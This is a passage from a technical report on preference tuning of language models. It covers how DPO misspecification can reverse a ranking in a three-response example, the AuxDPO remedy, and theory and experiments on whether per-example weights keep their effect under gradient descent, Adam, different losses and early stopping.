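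Full cycles may be rare, but milder violations arise whenever annotators differ. Suppose half of them follow a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for three responses, and the other half choose at random, which fits a Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards. When the two groups are pooled, 73% of choices favour the first response over the second, and 73% favour the second over the third. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, those figures would imply that 88% favour the first over the third, but only 75% do.

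Some ways of collecting data avoid this problem. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two separate distributions, the resulting preferences always have a Bradley-Terry form. So if a developer takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, some set of rewards fits the data exactly. There is no such guarantee when people choose between two responses from the same model.

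In their work on how sampling shapes IPO, Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent order, for any number of responses above two, where changing the sampling can put the best response in any position except last. They also prove that IPO keeps the right order under every sampling scheme if preferences grow stronger along the ranking, meaning that the preference for first over third is at least as strong as the preference for first over second or second over third. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property. But the proof gives each response its own free parameter, which a language model does not have.

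### Rewards that the language model cannot express

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and attribute DPO's misspecification to the language model's limited number of parameters. The true rewards for all $m$ combinations of a prompt and a response form a single point in an $m$-dimensional space. A language model with $d$ parameters can express only some points in this space through DPO's implicit reward, and these form a surface with at most $d$ dimensions. In practice, $d$ is far smaller than $m$.

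They prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the point on this surface that minimizes

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D\big(\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. This is a projection of the true reward onto the surface. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts. If it isn't, the counts determine where the projection lands. A label-independent weight multiplies its pair's count, so it moves the projection too.

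To study the surface, Gopalan and colleagues replace it with a flat approximation near the reference model. For a small change in the parameters,

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^\top (\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ denotes the reference model's parameters. The approximation requires a large $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ lets the model reach a given reward with less movement, of order $1/\beta$. The error of the approximation shrinks at the same rate. The default $\beta$ of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used is a long way from this regime, so conclusions that depend on the flat picture may not carry over to ordinary DPO runs. The projection result itself holds at any $\beta$.

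### A reversal with three responses

Their central example has one prompt, three responses and one trainable parameter, $\theta$. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, in order, so response 2 is the best and response 3 is the worst. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely. The model can only express rewards of the form $(a, -a, 0)$ plus a shared constant, where $a = \beta\theta$.

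No value of $a$ ranks the three responses correctly. Response 2 ranks above response 1 only if $a$ is negative, but response 1 ranks above response 3 only if $a$ is positive.

Give the comparison of responses 1 and 3 a weight of $w$ and the other two comparisons a weight of 1. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2\big[\sigma(2a)-\sigma(-1)\big] + \big[\sigma(a)-\sigma(-2)\big] + w\big[\sigma(a)-\sigma(1)\big] = 0$$

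At $a = 0$, the first two terms are 0.46 and 0.38, which push $a$ down, and the third is $-0.23w$, which pushes it up. They balance at $w = 0.843/0.231 = 3.65$. The best response comes first when $w$ is below 3.65, because $a$ is then negative, and last when $w$ is above 3.65, because $a$ is then positive.

With equal weights the solution is $a = -0.43$, and with $w = 10$ it is $a = 0.40$. Gopalan and colleagues report both values. They give the second for a dataset with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five comparisons of each of the other pairs. The crossing point of 3.65 and the predicted probabilities below are this report's calculations from the paper's setup.

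| Preference | True probability | Equal weights | Weight 10 on responses 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 73% | 70% | 31% |
| 2 over 3 | 88% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 over 3 | 73% | 40% | 60% |

With equal weights, the model ends up on the wrong side of 50% for one comparison. The heavy weight corrects that comparison but puts the other two on the wrong side. At $\beta = 1$, the average true reward of the model's responses is 2 before training. It rises to 2.17 with equal weights but falls to 1.90 with the heavy weight.

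The labels here are clean and unlimited, the optimization is exact, and the weight does not depend on which response won. The model's inability to express the true rewards is enough to cause the reversal. The example does not need a large $\beta$ either, because the flat picture is exact when log-probabilities are linear in $\theta$ apart from the normalizing constant, as they are in this model. A small $\beta$ makes the consequences more extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, the equally weighted model writes response 2 about 99% of the time, and the reweighted model writes response 1 about 98% of the time.

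The weight has to be fairly large. A weight of 3, the most that HelpSteer2-Preference used, would still leave the best response narrowly in first place, with $a$ at about −0.075. The threshold is specific to this example, and real datasets can contain much larger imbalances in how often they compare different kinds of response, even if no one has chosen a weight.

### Why a separate reward model can help

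The older two-stage method would avoid this reversal. A reward model with its own score for each response can represent the preferences exactly, so it would learn the gaps between 2, 3 and 1 under any positive weights. The reinforcement learning stage then uses only those scores, not the comparison counts. In the flat approximation, it ends at $a = -0.5$, which ranks the best response first.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a more general version. If the reward model can express the true reward but the language model cannot express the ideal policy, the two-stage method still finds the best language model in the class. DPO can miss it even with unlimited data, and collecting fresh pairs from the current model does not always fix this. If instead only the language model is expressive enough, DPO recovers the ideal policy,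 while the two-stage method can miss it by optimizing a distorted reward. The same weights could therefore change the result of one method but not the other.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a language model is less likely than a reward model of the same size to represent the preferences exactly. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A DPO-trained model has to express the reward through its choice of each token, which is a harder function to represent because each choice depends on all the ways the reference model might continue from there. This argument doesn't establish how large the error would be for a large model.

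### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's reward inside the logistic function. Unrestricted offsets could fit the preferences by themselves, leaving the language model nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, according to the flat approximation, would not change the outcome of the reinforcement learning stage.

In the three-response example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset, while response 3 can have any offset. Raising the rewards of responses 1 and 2 together gives the model no reason to favour either, and its single parameter can only trade one against the other. The true rewards now split exactly:

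$$(2,\,3,\,1) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (2.5,\;2.5,\;1)$$

The first part is a reward the model can represent, and the second is an allowed offset. Together they reproduce every preference probability, so the problem is well-specified again and the invariance result applies. In the experiment, AuxDPO reached $a = -0.50$ both with equal counts and with the 50-to-5 imbalance, while DPO's value changed sign.

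For real language models, AuxDPO trains two offsets per preference pair and replaces the strict restriction with a penalty estimated from each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in fields such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. They also compared how well three models ranked responses, and AuxDPO improved the rankings most in nearly every comparison, although IPO beat it once. AuxDPO needed nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

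These gains are large, but they don't show that misspecification caused DPO's shortfall. Extra parameters for every training pair could help in other ways, for instance by absorbing mislabelled pairs. One result does fit the misspecification explanation. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear when they trained only the last layer or a low-rank adapter (a small set of added parameters), as one would expect if the problem is a lack of capacity. A more direct test would change the weights on the same pairs and check whether DPO's rankings change while AuxDPO's do not. They ran that comparison only on the three-response example.

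### How much of this applies to large models?

Larger models can express more rewards, but scale may not remove the problem. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied this for kernel ridge regression, a penalized form of least squares. Depending on the kernel, it can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible functions, including an idealized kind of neural network. They prove that the fitted function converges to the closest approximation of the true function in the model class, with closeness defined by the weights. All the weightings they allow lead to the true function if the class contains it. Otherwise, importance weights are needed to get the best approximation for the target population. This can happen even in a flexible class. For example, a class of smooth functions cannot contain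 a true function with a sudden jump.

Flexibility therefore helps only because it brings the model closer to representing the preferences exactly. How close large language models get is an open question, and the theoretical arguments on both sides are weaker than they look.

Gopalan and colleagues argue largely by counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token responses, and an 8-billion-parameter model cannot assign an arbitrary reward to each of them. But human preferences are not arbitrary. People tend to give similar responses similar rewards, and a model might represent such rewards with very little error. The counting argument proves that the model cannot represent some reward functions, but it does not show that these include the ones people actually hold.

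Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, assume without measuring it that very large networks have a small approximation error. They attribute DPO's failures instead to a reference model that strongly favours the rejected responses. If they are right, changing the weights on well-labelled pairs would barely change the ideal solution, and developers should worry more about the reference model.

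Wills and colleagues come closest to a direct reply to Gopalan and colleagues, and they call the two analyses complementary. In their error bound, the part due to limited capacity falls toward zero as the network grows, while the part due to preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model stays the same. However, the capacity guarantee is very weak for anything like text. Even for an input of only 100 numbers and the smoothest rewards their theorem covers, halving the capacity term requires increasing the network's depth times width by a factor of roughly 34 million. Real networks probably do far better than the theorem guarantees.

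The three-response example proves that a ranking can be reversed, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It is most relevant when developers train only a small part of the model, when the weights differ by large factors, or when annotators disagree in ways that no single reward can capture. When developers fully fine-tune a large model with weights between 1 and 3, the weights seem more likely to change how confident the model is about some comparisons than to reverse a ranking.

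Real datasets are also finite, so a model with far more parameters than training pairs may be able to fit every pair and still be unable to express the true reward across all the prompts it will receive. The projection argument concerns the fit across all prompts, because it assumes unlimited labels on every pair that counts. When the model can fit the training set completely, no errors are left for the weights to distribute.

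## What happens to the weights when training fits every example?

Training data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every pair a positive reward margin. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because doubling every margin always lowers it, and the parameters can grow forever. Infinitely many settings rank all the training pairs correctly but disagree about new ones. The setting a model approaches depends on the training algorithm, and researchers call an algorithm's tendency toward a particular setting its implicit bias. For linear models trained on the logistic loss, positive per-example weights affect the path the parameters take during training but not which setting they approach.

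### The max-margin solution

In a linear model, each pair $i$ has a fixed vector $x_i$, and its margin is $m_i = \theta \cdot x_i$. A reward model with fixed features has this form, with $x_i$ equal to the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then behaves as

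$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Here $t$ counts the steps. The theorem holds for any separable dataset and any starting point, provided the step size is constant and small enough. The residual $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The vector $\hat\theta$ is the max-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, its direction maximizes the smallest margin among vectors of a given length. Since $\log t$ outgrows the residual, the direction of $\theta(t)$ tends to that of $\hat\theta$.

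The cause is the exponential tail of the loss. At large margins the gradient factor $\sigma(-m)$ is nearly $e^{-m}$, so the factor for a pair with a margin of 5 is about 150 times as large as for one with a margin of 10. If the parameters double, those margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to 22,000. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins contribute to the gradient. These examples are the support vectors, and $\hat\theta$ is a sum of their vectors with non-negative coefficients $\alpha_i$.

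The distance between the two directions shrinks extremely slowly. For almost all datasets it falls as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The training loss falls much faster, as $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the norm of the last layer only doubled. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though the validation loss more than doubled.

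### Weights as duplicates

Giving an example a positive whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it, which doesn't change $\hat\theta$ because the condition $\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1$ rules out the same vectors whether it appears once or three times. Positive fractional weights don't change $\hat\theta$ either, because multiplying all the weights by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers and only rescales the step size. A weight of zero removes the condition, so the max-margin solution can change if the example was a support vector.

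Positive weights do leave a trace in the residual, and another theorem by Soudry and colleagues gives its size. It holds for almost all datasets, with the extra condition that the support vectors span the same space as the full dataset. The residual then tends to a fixed vector $\tilde\theta$ that satisfies $\eta\, e^{-\tilde\theta\cdot x_i} = \alpha_i$ for every support vector, where $\eta$ is the step size. Giving example $i$ a weight of $w_i$ multiplies its gradient by $w_i$, and the same argument leads to $\eta\, w_i\, e^{-\tilde\theta\cdot x_i} = \alpha_i$. Taking logarithms, the margin of a support vector late in training is

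$$m_i(t) \approx \log t + \log w_i + \log\frac{\eta}{\alpha_i}$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend only on the data, so a support vector's weight changes its margin only by adding the offset $\log w_i$. A weight of 3 adds 1.1 and a weight of 100 adds 4.6, while the margin itself grows without limit. The weights of all other examples don't appear in the equations for $\tilde\theta$, so in the limit they affect neither the direction nor the offset.

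### Two examples with weights of 8 and 1

A case with an exact solution shows how the effect fades. Take two examples whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, start from zero, and let the steps become infinitely small, so that $t$ is now continuous time. Because the vectors are orthogonal, neither example affects the other's margin, and each margin obeys

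$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w\,e^{-m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(t) = \log(1+wt)$$

The max-margin direction lies exactly halfway between the two examples. The last column gives the angle between it and the model's direction.

| Time $t$ | Margin, weight 8 | Margin, weight 1 | Ratio | Gap | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.49 | 36° |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 3.2 | 1.50 | 27° |
| 10,000 | 11.29 | 9.21 | 1.2 | 2.08 | 6° |
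| Limit | infinite | infinite | 1 | 2.08 | 0° |

At the start, the ratio of the margins is 8, matching the ratio of the weights. It then falls toward 1, while the gap between the margins rises to $\log 8 = 2.08$ and stays there. The last part of the fall is very slow, and the ratio reaches 1.1 only at $t = 8^{10}$, or about a billion.

The direction determines how the model classifies new inputs. Suppose a new input has a component of 0.5 along the first example and −0.8 along the second, so its score is $0.5\,m_1 - 0.8\,m_2$. Without weights, the two margins are equal and the score is always negative. With weights of 8 and 1, the score is +0.54 at $t = 1$ but −1.72 at $t = 10{,}000$, so the weights change the model's answer early in training, but further training undoes the change. If the second component is −0.55 instead, the weighted model disagrees with the unweighted one until $t$ reaches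 about a billion.

With the logistic loss, the margin solves $m + e^m = 1 + wt$ instead. It grows about half as fast at first, but the gap has the same limit.

### Speed of convergence, and conflicting labels

Before any of this theory was applied to weights, Byrd and Lipton had seen the effect of weights fade during the training of neural networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, set out to explain those experiments. For a linear model on separable data, with every weight between $1/M$ and $M$, they bound the distance between the model's direction and the max-margin direction by a constant times

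$$\frac{\log n + D(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest value the smallest margin can reach, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The distribution $p^*$ describes how much each example contributes to the max-margin solution, and $D$ compares $p^*$ with the weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The bound tends to zero for any allowed weights. It falls fastest when the weights resemble $p^*$ and so concentrate on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

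Xu and colleagues confirmed this on small synthetic datasets, where giving larger weights to examples with smaller margins sped up convergence. The bound only weakly supports using such weights, because it also contains $M$. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are support vectors and contribute equally. With equal weights, the divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6. Giving the support vectors a weight of 30 and the rest 1/30 reduces the divergence to 0.1, but $M$ rises from about 1 to 30, so the bound as a whole gets worse.

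Weights can have a permanent effect when the data are not separable. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into its largest separable part and a remainder whose labels conflict. In the directions that the remainder spans, the parameters stay finite and converge to the unique minimum of the weighted loss. The error falls roughly as $\log^2 t/t$, much faster than the effect of the weights fades on the separable part.

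The conditions from the earlier sections still determine whether that minimum depends on the weights. Suppose the model has to give two prompts the same reward gap, and 70% of annotators prefer the first response on one prompt but only 40% do on the other. With equal weights, the model predicts 55% for both. Tripling the weight of the first prompt raises the prediction to 62.5%, and further training does not reverse the change. If the model could give each prompt its own gap, it would predict 70% and 40% under either weighting. So how long the weights matter depends heavily on whether the preference dataset contains conflicts that the model cannot fit.

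Xu and colleagues prove a narrower result for neural networks whose output scales with a power of the parameters, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. They add a penalty on the size of the parameters and show that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the smallest normalized margin of the best solution approaches its maximum for any bounded example weights. Weighted and unweighted networks may still differ, however. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many solutions with the same maximum margin, so the example weights might influence which one it reaches.

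### Squared loss and changing weights

With a squared loss, the weights can disappear completely. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a short proof for linear models with more parameters than examples. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i w_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big)$$

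where $y_i$ is the target value. Whatever the weights are, each step is a combination of the input vectors, so the total movement from the starting point always lies in the space that those vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point that can be reached in this way fits every target. A run whose training error goes to zero must therefore end there.

For orthogonal inputs of length 1, the remaining error on an example shrinks as $e^{-wt}$. At $t = 1$, an example with weight 8 has 0.03% of its error left and one with weight 1 has 37%. By $t = 10$, both have less than 0.01%. There is no lasting gap like $\log 8$, because each prediction converges to a finite target.

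This result is relevant to IPO. With unlimited labels, IPO's ideal solution can depend on the weights. But if a finite dataset has one label per pair and a linear model can hit every pair's target, IPO's squared loss leads to the same solution under any positive weights. Collecting more labels per pair can therefore make the weights matter more, because labels for the same pair may disagree and the model can't fit them all exactly.

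Zhai and colleagues index the weights in the proof by time to cover methods that change them during training. Their main example is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. They prove that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. In a small test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, they trained a linear model with no weights, with importance weights and with Group DRO. Group DRO's weights settled as the theorem requires, and all three runs converged to the same parameters.

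For the logistic loss, example weights that settle at positive values have been shown to lead to the max-margin solution. A second version of the result covers weights that never settle but stay above some positive level. This version assumes, rather than proves, that the loss goes to zero and that the direction of the model's parameters converges.

These results can fail when weights shrink toward zero. In the toy case with the exponential loss, a changing weight gives $m(t) = \log\big(1+\int_0^t w(s)\,ds\big)$. If the weight falls as $1/(1+t)^2$, the integral never exceeds 1, so the margin only approaches $\log 2$ while the margins of other examples grow forever. This could happen in preference tuning, for example with WPO, whose weights fall whenever training makes both responses less likely.

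### Wide networks and weak regularization

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks, whose parameters move so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting point stays accurate. On any new input of bounded size, the predictions of networks trained with and without per-example weights differ by at most a constant times $\text{width}^{-1/4}$. The gap shrinks to zero as width grows, but halving the bound takes 16 times the width. The proof requires the output layer's weights to start at zero, a change they made after finding an error in earlier work on the linear approximation.

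The extension does not work for the logistic loss without regularization, because the parameters must then grow without limit to fit separable data, and any linear approximation around the starting point eventually becomes useless. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$ on movement from the starting point, which keeps the parameters finite.

Such a penalty prevents the model from fitting the data exactly, but it preserves the effect of the weights only if it is strong enough to leave substantial training error. With squared loss, orthogonal inputs and a target of 1, the final prediction for an example with weight $w$ is $w/(w+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\mu = 0.01$, weights of 8 and 1 give predictions of 0.999 and 0.990, so the weights hardly matter. At $\mu = 1$, they give 0.89 and 0.50. For wide networks, Zhai and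 colleagues prove that if the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

Their result for the logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees that the regularized network agrees with a max-margin classifier that ignores the example weights, but only on inputs far enough from that classifier's boundary. The required distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\log(1/2\epsilon)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the training loss, so cutting the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the distance by only about a third. Even at very low training loss, predictions on inputs closer to the boundary could still depend on the example weights.

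A common objection to results of this kind is that a very wide network barely changes its internal features, whereas practical networks learn new ones. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed a small model that does learn features. They replaced the network's internal representation of each example with a freely trainable vector and used a squared loss. Weighted and unweighted training again ended with the same predictions, but they differed in the order of learning. When common classes had $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training took about $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency made the two times equal. The model avoids the assumption of fixed features, but it has no real inputs, so it can't show how weighted and unweighted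 training would differ on new examples.

### Is the loss function to blame?

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights fail because the loss has an exponential tail, not because the model has too many parameters. In the tail, an example with weight $w$ and margin $m$ has loss $w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$, so the weight shifts the margin by a constant, $\log w$, which becomes negligible as the margin grows.

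They propose a loss that falls as $1/m^a$ at large margins, for some positive power $a$. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, since $w/m^a = 1/(m/w^{1/a})^a$. They prove that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to

$$\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(\theta\cdot x_i)^a} \quad \text{subject to } \theta\cdot x_i > 0 \text{ for every } i$$

which clearly depends on the weights. For orthogonal examples of length 1, the solution has margins proportional to $w_i^{1/(a+2)}$. With $a = 1$, weights of 8 and 1 produce margins in the ratio 2 to 1, and the ratio never fades.

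The cube root in that result also explains the weight used in their main theorem. The theorem covers two classes that form clusters around orthogonal centres in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. The training set has $\tau$ times as many examples from one class as from the other, while the test set is balanced. The usual importance weight for the rare class would be $\tau$, but for $a = 1$ the theorem uses a weight close to $\tau^3$, because the balance between the two classes' gradients depends on the cube root of the weight. With that weight, the test error goes to zero as the problem grows if the clusters are far enough apart.

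In the same setting with Gaussian noise, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt d$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\|\mu\|$ is the distance of the cluster centres from the origin. The bound comes entirely from the rare class, which makes up half of the test set, so the classifier gets at least a quarter of the rare-class test examples wrong.

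Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks past 100% training accuracy without regularization. Some networks learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. Others learned to classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA training images fell into four groups defined by hair colour and sex, with between 33 and 1,446 images per group. Both test sets were balanced. "Raised" weights are importance weights to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA. The figures are mean test accuracies over ten runs.

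| Loss | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Importance | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Raised | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial | None | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial | Importance | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial | Raised | 63.0% | 82.7% |

Weights helped under the polynomial loss but not under cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss. Without weights, the polynomial loss did worse than cross-entropy, so the advantage over ordinary training is smaller than this pattern suggests. Simply stopping weighted cross-entropy training early gave 62.5% on CIFAR-10, almost matching the best result in the table, and 84.9% on CelebA, better than any CelebA result in the table.

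Deleting data sometimes worked better still. On CelebA, discarding images until the groups were the same size raised accuracy on the worst group to 72.1%, compared with 43.1% for importance weights under cross-entropy, although the standard error was 8.6 points. This fits the distinction between small and zero weights, since deletion can change the support vectors. However, deletion gave no improvement on CIFAR-10.

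### Margin terms and per-pair betas

The same argument about tails applies to margin terms and per-pair betas, which resemble weights but act inside the logistic function. At a large reward gap $\Delta$, the loss with a margin term of $k$ is close to $e^k e^{-\Delta}$, so a margin term of 3 acts like a weight of about 20. On separable data, its influence on the direction fades as a weight's does. Giving each pair its own beta has a permanent effect because beta multiplies the quantity inside the function. In the toy case, a pair with a beta of 0.03 eventually moves its log-probability ratio ten times as far as a pair with a beta of 0.3.

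Practical networks may be far from these limits. Wang and colleagues tuned several rival methods on CIFAR-10, training each one until it fitted all the data. A loss that adds a constant to each class's score reached 66.9%, although in theory its effect should fade. A loss that multiplies the scores, whose effect should last, reached only 60.2%. The tuned polynomial loss reached 67.3%, and combining the additive and multiplicative changes gave 69.3%. Fitting every training example evidently doesn't erase the effect of an additive adjustment, and it may not erase the effect of a large weight either.

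*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also finds that weights can help between the extremes of unlimited data and heavy overparameterization. It studies retraining only the last layer of a network and derives weights that account for the number of usable dimensions. On vision tasks, these outperformed weights based on the usual ratio of class frequencies. Like the cubed weights, this suggests that a weight chosen for its effect on the average loss may be the wrong size for a model that can fit its training data.

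In preference tuning, the logistic loss makes the ideal reward gap equal to the log-odds, and changing the loss's tail removes that property. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4.4, 2.2 and 0. People then prefer the first to the second, and the second to the third, 90% of the time, and the first to the third 98.8% of the time. Under the polynomial loss from these experiments, the ideal gaps for the three comparisons are about 1.8, 1.8 and 5.1. The first two gaps sum to about 3.6, not 5.1, so no set of rewards can match all three. The polynomial loss therefore has the same problem as IPO, and weights would change its ideal solution even with unlimited data.

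### Adam

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative, not plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that a linear model trained with Adam, using the gradient over the whole dataset at each step, converges to a different max-margin solution than one trained with gradient descent. Adam maximizes the smallest margin for a given size of the largest parameter, rather than for a given Euclidean length of the parameter vector.

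The duplication argument still applies. Copies of an example don't change its margin, so whole-number weights can't change this solution either. The weights' effect may also fade sooner than under gradient descent. With a suitably decaying learning rate, the smallest margin approaches its maximum at a rate close to $t^{-1/3}$, compared with $1/\log t$ for gradient descent. In the toy case, if each of the two examples depends on its own parameter, a constant weight multiplies both the gradient and the measure of its size, so the weight cancels and the two margins are equal from the first step. When several examples share a parameter, as in any real network, their relative weights still affect the update.

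The proof leaves out a constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training continued forever, the gradients would become smaller than this constant, and Adam would then behave like gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues argue that real runs end long before that, and their simulations with the constant included matched their theory.

In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found that when Adam uses one example per step, the solution it converges to depends on the data. On some datasets it is the same max-margin solution as for gradient descent, on others it is the full-batch Adam solution, and on random Gaussian data it was neither. They prove convergence to the gradient descent solution for data in which all the coordinates of an example have the same magnitude. In that proof, Adam acts like gradient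 descent with changing example weights that stay between two positive bounds, so weights bounded in this way can keep changing without affecting the final direction.

In general, though, the duplication argument fails for small-batch Adam, because its denominator accumulates the squares of individual gradients. An example with weight 2 adds four times its squared gradient, whereas two copies add only two times. Weighting and copying are therefore different operations here, so a theorem about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

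### From linear models to language models

None of these theorems covers ordinary DPO, which combines a nonlinear network, a logistic loss, small batches and an Adam-like optimizer, with no explicit cap on the margins. The closest result for deep networks, from Soudry and colleagues, assumes that only one layer is trained and that the pattern of active units eventually stops changing. Zhai and colleagues say the two main limitations of their work are its assumptions that the network is linear or very wide and that training doesn't stop early.

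The theorems also describe a model only by its direction, which is enough for a classifier because only the sign of its score matters. For a language model, the size of the margin matters too. In DPO, a permanent offset of $\log 8$ in the margin corresponds to 20.8 nats of log-probability ratio at $\beta = 0.1$, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about a billion. This may have little effect on behaviour for the pair itself, because training has already moved the odds much further. In the toy case at $t = 10{,}000$, the pair with weight 1 has a margin of 9.2, which multiplies its odds by about $10^{40}$. The way these changes spread to other responses and prompts matters more, and linear theory reduces it to fixed overlaps between vectors.

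Preference tuning also differs from classifier training in its starting point. With the logistic loss, the limiting direction of a linear model is the same wherever training begins. That is reassuring for a classifier with random initial parameters, but a language model has nearly all its knowledge before preference tuning begins, and the reference model's probabilities are supposed to keep shaping its answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 8 has about the same effect as a reference model that favours one response by 20 nats. In the linear picture, both effects become negligible only when the margins have grown far beyond that size, so a run long enough to make the weights negligible would also remove the reference model's influence.

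## How much do early stopping and regularization preserve the effect of weights?

In linear models on separable data, example weights lose their influence only after very long training, and a strong enough penalty on large parameters can preserve it. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it mostly disappeared later unless something kept the network's predictions from becoming ever more confident.

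### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Their main experiment used 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network to tell the two apart under 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. They ran each weighting nine times with different random starting points. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), with no regularization.

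The effect was measured by the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share followed the weights closely. After 1,000 epochs it had no clear relation to them, and every model was between 80% and 85% accurate. The effect of the most extreme weightings took the longest to fade. The shares began to converge only long after the networks had classified every training image correctly, so weights can still affect a model that has reached perfect training accuracy.

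Byrd and Lipton also measured how often the models agreed on individual images. They took a majority vote over the nine runs for each of the 17 weightings, and on an average test image 82% of the 17 votes agreed. Among nine runs with the same weighting, 78% agreed. On images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weights therefore seems to matter no more than changing the random starting point. The comparison slightly favors this conclusion, because majority votes vary less than single runs. Agreement by chance is also well above zero on this measure, since 17 coin flips would agree 60% of the time on average and nine would agree 64%.

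The effect of weights also faded on text as training went on. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. A run of normal length would have ended while the weights still had a large effect.

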